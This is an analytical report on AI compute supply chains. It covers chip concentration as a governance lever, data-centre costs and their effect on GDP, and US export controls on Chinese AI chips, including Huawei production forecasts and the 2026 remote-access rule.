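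The opposing argument is that governments may one day need to slow or stop dangerous AI development, and can do so only while a few companies make all the chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep it concentrated. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

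*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a restriction could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored data centre. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory so that none went missing.

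New chips are easier to track than old ones because a handful of plants produce them all. Tracking them would also soon cover most of the world's computing capacity. If sales grew in 2026 as they did in 2025, more than 60% of the capacity ever sold would be less than a year old by December 2026. Barnett adds that governments may recognise the point where control becomes impossible only after passing it, and that if chipmaking spread widely, this would be hard to reverse. For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, this is a strong reason to accept some risk of supply disruptions.

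Concentration alone would not preserve control for long. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, in roughly two to eight years, 16 chips could complete a training run that takes 100,000 chips today, in the same amount of time. Both proposals therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which would be much harder to police than chip factories. A trained model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so control over chip production does little to contain a dangerous model that already exists.

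A second source of helium or tungsten gas makes chip production more reliable without making AI chips harder to track. Governments can diversify these inputs freely, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they should. Reliability and tracking conflict for EUV machines, advanced fabs, HBM and packaging, where every new producer is another place to monitor.

Even there, a few more plants in countries that would accept inspectors should be manageable. Barnett's minimum condition is that equipment should go only to countries likely to cooperate with future verification. An independent Chinese chip industry would be harder to manage. Chinese factories would be monitored under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, but without an agreement they would produce chips that no other government could track. Export controls help Barnett's plan only if they delay that industry more than they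 speed it up by encouraging China to build its own.

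## What do the models say about economic effects?

Building a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $35 billion, according to the research firm Bernstein's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion. Nvidia has said $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thinks refers to data centres with later, more expensive chips. Much of the money becomes income in other countries, so total spending is a poor guide to how much the host country's economy gains.

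### Where does each dollar go?

The table divides a dollar of construction spending using Bernstein's estimates. The last row is what the other rows leave over.

| Payment | Cents | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross profit on GPUs | 27–29 | Nvidia (United States) |
| Making the GPUs | 10–12 | TSMC (Taiwan), memory makers (South Korea, United States) |
| Networking | 13 | Designers such as Nvidia and Arista (United States) and their manufacturers |
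| Central processors and storage | 4 | Chip and storage makers in several countries |
| Power and cooling equipment | about 33 | Equipment makers such as Siemens Energy (Germany) and GE Vernova (United States), installers |
| Everything else | about 10 | Server assemblers, builders, landowners |

Gross profit is a company's sales minus its production costs. GPUs account for 39 cents of the dollar, so a 70% gross margin gives a gross profit of 27 cents. Bernstein's figure is 29 cents, perhaps because it used a slightly higher margin.

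Bernstein estimates that TSMC gets 2.5 to 3 cents for making the GPUs and that memory makers get 3 to 4. Memory's share is probably higher now. Epoch AI found that AI chip designers spent more than twice as much on high-bandwidth memory as on logic and packaging combined in late 2025, which would mean about 6 cents for memory. Makers of chipmaking equipment, such as ASML, get 3 to 4 cents, but this presumably comes from the foundries and memory makers, so it is not an extra cost.

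Electricity is a small expense by comparison. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion a year, assuming full power around the clock at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents, average use of 71%, and 14% extra for cooling and other losses:

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 = $590 million

The data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a share of the construction cost. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity makes up 7% of that.

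### Which countries earn the income?

The United States imported $379 billion of AI-related goods in 2025, 73% more than in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh summarised in *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter, and China less than a tenth. Waugh defines these goods broadly, including cooling equipment and refined copper.

These figures show where goods were shipped from, which can differ greatly from where the income went. If a Mexican factory ships a server worth $3 million, customs officials record $3 million of imports from Mexico. But most of that money may go to Taiwanese chipmakers, Korean memory makers and Nvidia, leaving Mexico with only the income from assembly and some parts.

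Nvidia's profit is especially hard to assign to a country, because the company is American but the United States imports its hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may understate American output if they don't fully record such profits as exports of services.

Waugh calculates that the effective American tariff rate in 2025 was 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on other goods. The rate on AI-related goods was lower because exemptions covered about 69% of those imports. He also estimates that the American trade deficit would have been 16% smaller without AI's effects on trade.

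### How does GDP count a data centre?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending on final goods and services and removing the part that paid for foreign production:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s costs $4.5 million to install, including $3 million for the rack itself. If an American company imports the whole rack, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so American GDP rises by $1.5 million. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure already includes them, not because imports reduce American production.

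Once the rack is running, its output enters GDP separately, and the category depends on the buyer:

- A ChatGPT subscription for personal use is consumption.
- A training run on a rented cloud is investment, because statisticians count research and development as investment.
- A defence ministry's use of a model is government spending.
- A foreign company's use of an American data centre is an export.

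If a carmaker buys tokens to help run its factory, the tokens are an intermediate input, like steel. They add nothing to GDP directly, because the price of the cars already includes their cost. GDP rises only if the carmaker uses them to produce more or better cars, and the accounts would not show that AI was the cause.

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. In October 2025, cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a GB200 rack that cost about $190,000 a year to run. At the lowest price, the owner recovers the $4.5 million invested in the rack in 4.5 ÷ (6.6 − 0.19) = 0.7 years. Carpinelli and colleagues allow for other costs and estimate that payback takes around a year.

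This prediction depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that customers pay close to list price, although large customers usually negotiate discounts. If the owner got half the list price and rented the rack out 80% of the time, the payback time would be 1.8 years. The other is that most AI services go to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues had no data on this, and AI labs sell many of their tokens to businesses, whose purchases often count as intermediate inputs.

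### How much has AI added to American growth?

A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If investment in computers were 1% of GDP and grew 40% in a year, it would add 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth, before subtracting imports. If investment then stayed at that new level, it would add nothing to growth the following year.

The best-known estimate comes from *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study. According to CFO Dive, it found that AI added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than the 0.81 points that technology investment added in 2000, during the dot-com era. The estimate counts four categories: information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction (Wells, 2026,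 *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). None of these subtracts imports, so 0.97 appears to be a gross figure.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates AI's contribution with and without imports. The table compares its results, as reported by Axios in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), with the other two estimates.

| Source | Period | Points of growth before imports | After imports |
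|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | more than 1 | almost 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q2 2025 | not given | 0.6 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q3 2025 | not given | 0.2 |
| Rubinton and Patro | Q1–Q3 2025 | 0.97 | not given |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

With imports subtracted, Carpinelli and colleagues' estimates average just under 0.4 percentage points, well under half the St. Louis figure. They say this was about 20% of American growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%. Consumer spending added far more in the second and third quarters, at 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points.

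None of these estimates isolates AI, because the national accounts have no category for it. Soto and colleagues count all software and all computers, including ordinary office machines, but leave out networking equipment. They also subtract only part of computer imports, since households buy some of them, and they estimate that part using the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. Companies buy nearly all servers, so this method probably subtracts too little and overstates AI's contribution.

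Estimates of how much technology investment contributes to growth can vary greatly with the definition used. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment in the broadest sense, before subtracting imports, accounted for 50.2% of American economic growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the latest official figures, reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government raised its first estimate of 3.4% partly because AI-related investment was stronger than it had thought. In that first estimate, investment grew at a rate of 37.4% in computers and 9.6% in software, while housing investment fell 3.3%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

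Imports of all kinds subtracted about 2.6 points from growth in the quarter, according to 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*. The same article reports that consumer spending grew 4.2%. Since that spending is about two-thirds of the economy, it added nearly 3 points, so AI was again not the only source of growth.

### Who profits from scarcity?

When one link limits output, its owners can raise their prices until they capture most of the profit in the chain. Suppose buyers will pay $10,000 for an AI chip. The memory costs $2,000 to make and everything else costs $3,000, which leaves $5,000 of profit. If memory is scarce and chip designers bid against each other for it, memory makers can charge up to $7,000 and take the whole $5,000. If they then expand and packaging becomes the bottleneck, the packaging companies can take it instead. (These numbers are invented.)

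In practice, Nvidia earns far more than the memory makers, although memory is the scarcer input. A chip design can be used for any number of chips, so Nvidia's profit comes from a lack of close rivals. The OECD estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the AI GPU market, and attributes this partly to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which is the de facto industry standard. Long contracts can also stop memory makers from raising prices as soon as memory runs short.

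Large customers are trying to keep some of Nvidia's profit by designing their own chips. Bernstein assumes that the suppliers of such chips earn a gross margin of about 50%. GPUs account for 39 cents of every dollar spent, of which about 12 cents covers production, so at a 50% margin the same chips would cost 23 cents. Saving 16 cents per dollar would let a company build nearly 19% more racks with the same budget. More of the money would then go to foundries and memory makers, because each extra rack needs their products.

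The OECD describes several other companies that have expanded into neighbouring links in the supply chain. ASML bought makers of light sources and took a 24.9% stake in a Zeiss subsidiary that makes optical parts for ASML's machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel do more of their own advanced packaging, so they may eventually compete with specialist packaging companies. Nvidia has invested in Intel, which will make custom processors for Nvidia's systems.

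This vertical integration can lower costs because fewer companies add a profit margin along the way, but it can also harm competition. The OECD notes that cloud companies have typically offered the chips they design only through their own clouds, so a customer who builds software around one of these chips may find it hard to leave that cloud. In a shortage, a company that owns both a cloud and an AI lab can serve its own lab before rival labs. Gorshkov and Hentov, in *The AI value chain*, also expect scarcity to favour large, integrated companies because they can secure the inputs.

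### What would a shortage of inference mean for users?

If demand for tokens outgrew supply, the price would rise until some users stopped buying them. Those who could pay least would stop first, though they might need the service as much as anyone else.

Suppose an AI system can do a task that would take a person an hour. The task is worth $50 to a company that pays its staff $50 an hour, and $3 to a company in a poorer country that pays $3. At a price of $1, both companies buy. If a shortage raises the price to $5, the richer country's company still saves $45, but the poorer country's company goes back to doing the work by hand. Within a country, a shortage would likewise price out a small charity before a bank, or a student before a paid subscriber.

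Providers can also limit use or offer smaller models instead of raising prices. Equal quotas would protect small users better than higher prices would, but companies have a reason to cut free services first. Poorer users might then switch to Chinese models. Carpinelli and colleagues mention Chinese firms among the competitors that could gain.

Gorshkov and Hentov, who work for the investment firm State Street, expect computing to remain fairly expensive for several years and AI adoption to slow as a result. People who don't use AI also pay some of the cost, because the data-centre boom is raising the price of consumer electronics. Gorshkov and Hentov do not estimate how the effects differ between richer and poorer users.

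### Are companies building too much or too little?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, equal to about 2% of American GDP, according to *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026). Some of that money was spent abroad or on things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI puts investment in computing infrastructure within the United States at 1.4% of GDP in the same quarter, twice its earlier share.

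Some think companies are building more of this capacity than customers will pay for. *A huge chunk of U.S. GDP growth is being kept alive* (Edwards, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Deutsche Bank described the spending as having "no guaranteed return". CEPR, a Washington think tank, argues that the investment can pay off only if American productivity grows by 4% to 5% a year instead of 1.5% to 2%. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026.

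That threshold, a rise of 2.5 or 3 points in productivity growth, seems too high. By Epoch AI's estimates, a data centre that costs $38 billion to build needs $8.5 billion a year to cover all its costs, or about 22% of the building cost. The five companies spend $150 billion a quarter, or $600 billion a year, so each year of building requires about $134 billion of additional annual revenue, or 0.45% of American GDP. If customers kept half of the benefit and paid the other half to AI companies, productivity growth would have to rise by about 0.9 points. The required increase would be larger if spending kept growing, and smaller if much of the revenue came from abroad.

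The $8.5 billion annual cost assumes that servers last several years. Epoch AI estimates that it rises to about $13 billion if they last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A gigawatt powers about 480,000 GB200s, so to break even the owner has to earn about $2 per chip for every hour of the year, or $3 with a three-year life. The cheapest list price in October 2025 was $10.50 an hour. Prices could therefore fall a long way before a full data centre lost money, but a much smaller fall would cause losses for an owner that had promised large discounts or could not find enough customers.

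The opposing view is that supply is the limit. Elly Rostoum of CEPA argues that governments should worry less about a bubble than about failing to keep up with demand for computing, which she says has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Gorshkov and Hentov contrast the AI boom with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than customers needed. They note that vacancies in North American data centres are at their lowest in years.

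Full data centres are good evidence of a shortage at today's prices, but weaker evidence that the investment will pay off. AI labs rent much of the capacity with money from investors, including some of their suppliers, and they may offer services below cost to attract users. If that funding ended, the labs could stop renting even though people still wanted to use their models.

Anthropic's spending plans depend heavily on future growth. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, or four years if revenue doubled every year. Adding the $895 billion to the cloud companies'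 own spending plans would count some spending twice, because Anthropic's payments will cover some of the same data centres.

Both views could be right at different times. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so capacity that companies order during a shortage may open after demand has slowed. Carpinelli and colleagues think independent AI labs would then be most at risk, while companies with other businesses could absorb the losses. Falling rents for older chips would be an early warning. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Anthropic was still short of computing capacity and made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

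## What do the models say about export controls on China?

The United States restricts China's access to AI computing at three points: the machines and memory used to make chips, the finished chips, and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Forecasters agree that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's total computing power therefore depends largely on what the United States lets it buy and rent.

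### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI builds its 2026 forecast for Huawei from the memory available for each type of chip. The table shows the four sources. The third column converts the chips to H100-equivalents, at about 0.5 per new Ascend 950 and 0.79 per older 910C.

| Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 (950PR) | 380,000 |
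| Foreign HBM from the 2024 stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 (910C) | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 (950DT) | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 (950DT) | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's share would be 3.8%. Across the estimate's range, it is at most 6%.

To calculate the stockpile figure, Epoch AI starts with the 13 million or so HBM stacks that Chinese firms had, each holding 16 gigabytes, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails and wastes its memory, so these chips used 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, since each needs 160 gigabytes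 once failures are counted. Huawei also used memory smuggled during 2025 in place of some of the stockpile, which left enough for another 150,000.

The largest source in the table, Huawei's 950PR, is the least well explained. Epoch AI takes the figure of 750,000 chips from a press report of Huawei's plans and checks that Chinese memory makers could supply them. The 950PR doesn't use HBM, so something else must hold the number down, such as the supply of dies or limited demand for a chip with slow memory. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input, where slow memory matters less. An H100-equivalent count overstates how well the chip performs when generating output.

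### Chinese HBM is growing from a very low level

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these numbers and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

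A finished chip appears about five months after its memory wafer enters production, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises steadily during 2026, the first seven months provide about 86,000 wafers, and the last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000. The total is less than a third of the 360,000 wafers that a full year at the end-of-2026 rate of 30,000 a month would provide. By Epoch AI's own calculation, the delay and the gradual increase in production reduce Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

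With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI splits the difference between the two companies into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

Nvidia's overall lead over Huawei is its lead in memory supply multiplied by its lead in performance per gigabyte. In 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. In 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. Huawei gets much more memory by then, but Nvidia's lead per gigabyte also grows. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore account for most of the gap in 2026, while controls on the machines that make advanced logic matter more by 2028.

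The gap in 2028 is only about 32-fold when measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing speed. Memory bandwidth is the better measure for generating tokens, so Huawei is less far behind in running models than in training them. The gap in performance per dollar is smaller too. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

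Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. This calculation is much rougher because it assumes a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

### Why the forecasts for Huawei differ

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made an earlier forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). It has a median case and a high case with exactly twice as many chips. The next table compares both cases with estimates from Epoch AI and from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis.

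| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese HBM only) | about 1% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

McGuire's high case, presented as very aggressive, has Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make about that many. McGuire called this double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a much lower 2025 figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but may have confused this with SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. The conclusion hardly changes, because even the high case gives Huawei only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4%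 in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support in 2026. Almost all of the difference between their estimates comes from stockpiled memory and slower memory. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025 and thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile will last into 2026, and by then Huawei had designed a chip around slower memory.

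The agreement between the two forecasts for Chinese HBM is weaker evidence because Epoch AI's numbers for CXMT also come from SemiAnalysis, so an error by SemiAnalysis would make both wrong. But even doubling the supply of Chinese HBM in 2026 would only raise Huawei's output from 3.8% to about 4.4% of Nvidia's.

Annual production estimates for the older 910C are also fairly close. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives a range of 300,000 to 600,000, which includes Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 for 2026.

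### What if too few of the dies work?

All of these forecasts assume that SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese foundry, can make enough working dies. A simple formula connects yield, the share of dies that work, with their size:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%, which implies a D of 0.0026. At the same defect density, a die of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the 910C, would have a yield of 18%, and a die of 400 square millimetres, as in the 950, would have a yield of 35%. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer produces 3.3 times as many working ones.

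Huawei's newest chip is slower than the one before it. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that SMIC struggles to make advanced chips and that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC secretly made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. TSMC made nearly 3 million of these dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, before the US tightened its rules.

Real yields may be much lower than 35%. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips. At 5%, SMIC would need seven times as many wafers as at 35% to make the same number of 950s. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts are upper limits if logic or packaging runs short before HBM does.

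Even working chips may deliver less than their rated speed. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, though its rated speed is about 79% of the H100's. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system. Its newest system is designed for 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested.

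### Machines and the MATCH Act

China can't buy EUV machines, so SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with DUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to make their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

The controls on DUV machines are looser. Immersion machines, which shine the light through water, are the most precise kind of DUV. In October 2025, IFP reported that ASML could still sell some older immersion models, such as the NXT:1980, to most Chinese buyers. These can still make 7 nm dies and advanced HBM. IFP recommends banning sales of all immersion machines to China, where domestic makers have no share of the market. A Chinese prototype exists, but ASML took 15 years to get from its first commercial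 immersion machine to one that TSMC used for 7 nm production.

A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would tighten the controls on DUV machines and on servicing the ones that Chinese factories already have. A ban on sales stops production from growing, while a ban on servicing can reduce existing production. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory has 100 machines and buys 10 more each year. After three years it has 130 with no ban and 100 with a ban on sales. If a ban on servicing also makes 10% of the remaining machines fail each year, it has 73 working machines.

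The effect of the servicing ban depends heavily on how long the machines last without ASML's help. If only 2% fail each year, the factory still has 94% of them after three years, and the ban has achieved little. Chinese engineers could do some repairs themselves and take parts from broken machines. None of the forecasts for Huawei include an estimate of the failure rate, so they can't show how much the servicing part of the MATCH Act would reduce Chinese chip production.

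ASML and the Dutch government object to the proposal. ASML would bear much of the cost through lost sales and service income, and an American law would govern what a Dutch company can do with its own machines. DUV machines also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the losses would extend well beyond AI. A ban would also have to cover Japan, because Nikon and Canon make DUV machines there and could otherwise take over some of ASML's sales.

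Even a complete ban on DUV sales would leave China another way to improve its chips. Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, starting with phone chips and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Epoch AI finds that American controls don't cover most of the machines that join the dies. At Besi, a leading maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Stacking won't quickly close the gap with American chips, because Nvidia plans to stack more advanced dies two years earlier.

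### The Institute for Progress scenarios

In October 2025, President Trump was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the speed of a B300 at about half the price. IFP estimated how many times more computing power American buyers would get than Chinese buyers in 2026 under nine scenarios.

Its inputs are 6.89 million B300-equivalents from American designers and 167,000 from Chinese ones. (A B300-equivalent is the computing power of one B300, which IFP counts as 3.8 H100s.) American buyers get three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and partner countries get the rest. The calculation is then:

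US advantage = 0.75 × (P − X) ÷ (C + X)

P is American production, C is Chinese production and X is the number of American chips that China gets. This version assumes that supply is fixed, so every chip that goes to China is one fewer for everyone else. If chipmakers can expand production to serve China, P replaces P − X.

| American chips China gets | X, in B300-equivalents | Advantage if supply expands | Advantage if supply is fixed |
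|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of all planned production, smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all planned production | 3.10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1) |

The formula reproduces all the published ratios. But for the last row with expanding supply, IFP writes that China buys 31% of planned production. The published ratio of 1.6 requires China to buy 45% of planned production, which would be 31% of production after it expands.

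The 31-fold American advantage is fragile because it comes from dividing by a very small Chinese total, 167,000. IFP got that total by averaging two forecasts for Huawei and adding 50% for other Chinese designers. Treating Epoch AI's newer Huawei forecast the same way gives about 348,000, which cuts the advantage from 31 to 15. If China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned production, the newer forecast only lowers the advantage from 4.0 to 3.5, because purchases make up most of China's total. IFP's finding that sales would greatly reduce the American advantage holds with either forecast.

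The ratios also cover only one year of new chips. By the customs-based estimates, the United States had about 72% of the world's computing power and China 10%, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Adding IFP's figures for 2026 to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would raise that ratio to about 13 to 1 if there were no sales or smuggling to China, or lower it to about 5 to 1 if 26% of Nvidia's planned production were sold there. Even in the scenario where China gets more new chips than the United States, the United States would have about 1.7 times as much installed computing power as China.

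IFP argues that limiting China to the B30A, which is half a B300, wouldn't have held it back much, because buyers could use twice as many chips. It estimates that servers are 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%. For the same total speed, a B30A cluster would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, 2 times for networking and 0.8 times for energy, or 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24 times as much overall. A government subsidy could cover the extra 24%. The 1.24 figure is rough, because the B30A's specifications were only press reports at the time.

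### The H200 decision

Trump declined to approve the B30A, and on 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 instead. The H200 is an older chip with over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could previously sell to China.

The January 2026 rule put this into effect. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a total processing performance of about 15,800, but the B30A would not have, at about 30,000. Besides meeting the limit of half of American shipments and the condition on foundry capacity, exporters must show that sales to China won't delay any American order and must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Buyers must screen their own customers.

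An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test a sample from each shipment. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip packaged in Taiwan has to pass through America on its way to China.

McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In IFP's formula, 3 million H200s are about 790,000 B300-equivalents, which gives an American advantage of 5.4 if supply expands. If memory is the bottleneck, the advantage falls to 4.2, because the memory in 3 million H200s could have gone into nearly 1.5 million B300s. An H200 uses half as much HBM as a B300 but has only about a quarter of its speed. IFP's formula doesn't account for this because it counts only computing power.

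The volume limit probably rules out sales to China as large as 3 million H200s, because American customers would need to have received 6 million. Nvidia had sold only about 4 million H100s and H200s combined outside China by late 2025, according to its chief executive. Even if all of those had been H200s for American customers, China's limit would have been 2 million, and American customers would have to buy many more of an old chip to raise it.

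A licence also doesn't guarantee a sale. In 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip. McGuire considers this a negotiating tactic to get better chips, while IFP says it may also have been an attempt to create demand for domestic ones. A model can calculate how much computing power China would gain from a given number of H200s, but it can't predict how many the Chinese government will let companies buy.

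### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export law covered shipping a chip but not renting out remote access to it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this exclusion to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing cloud computing was not an export.

Another gap, for Chinese companies' own foreign data centres, opened in May 2025, when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. About a year later, the department said it would enforce licence requirements for chips sent to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips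 they already had.

The November rule addresses renting by controlling chip shipments to data centres. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it covers data centres that serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 200 B300 chips, or fewer than three racks of 72.

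The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Its official text covers data centres outside embargoed nations if they serve companies from those nations, although a summary of Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in the embargoed nations themselves. If a data centre starts serving companies from embargoed nations after it receives its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

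The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The official text makes the rule effective on publication, 19 November 2026. A 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". News reports differ on when the rule takes effect, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives 90 days.

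It is hard to say how much computing power the rule will take from Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents of American chips. It subtracts those sold to China or to companies that don't offer cloud services, then those that frontier labs use. This leaves about 11 million, an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent, since many other customers use the same clouds. If Chinese companies rented only a tenth of that, their rented computing power would nearly equal what they owned at the end of 2025.

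Estimates based on China's AI use are too wide to show how much compute it rents. ChinaTalk calculates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any time. The count of owned and smuggled chips, 1.8 million, falls within that range, so China could be renting a million H100-equivalents or almost none.

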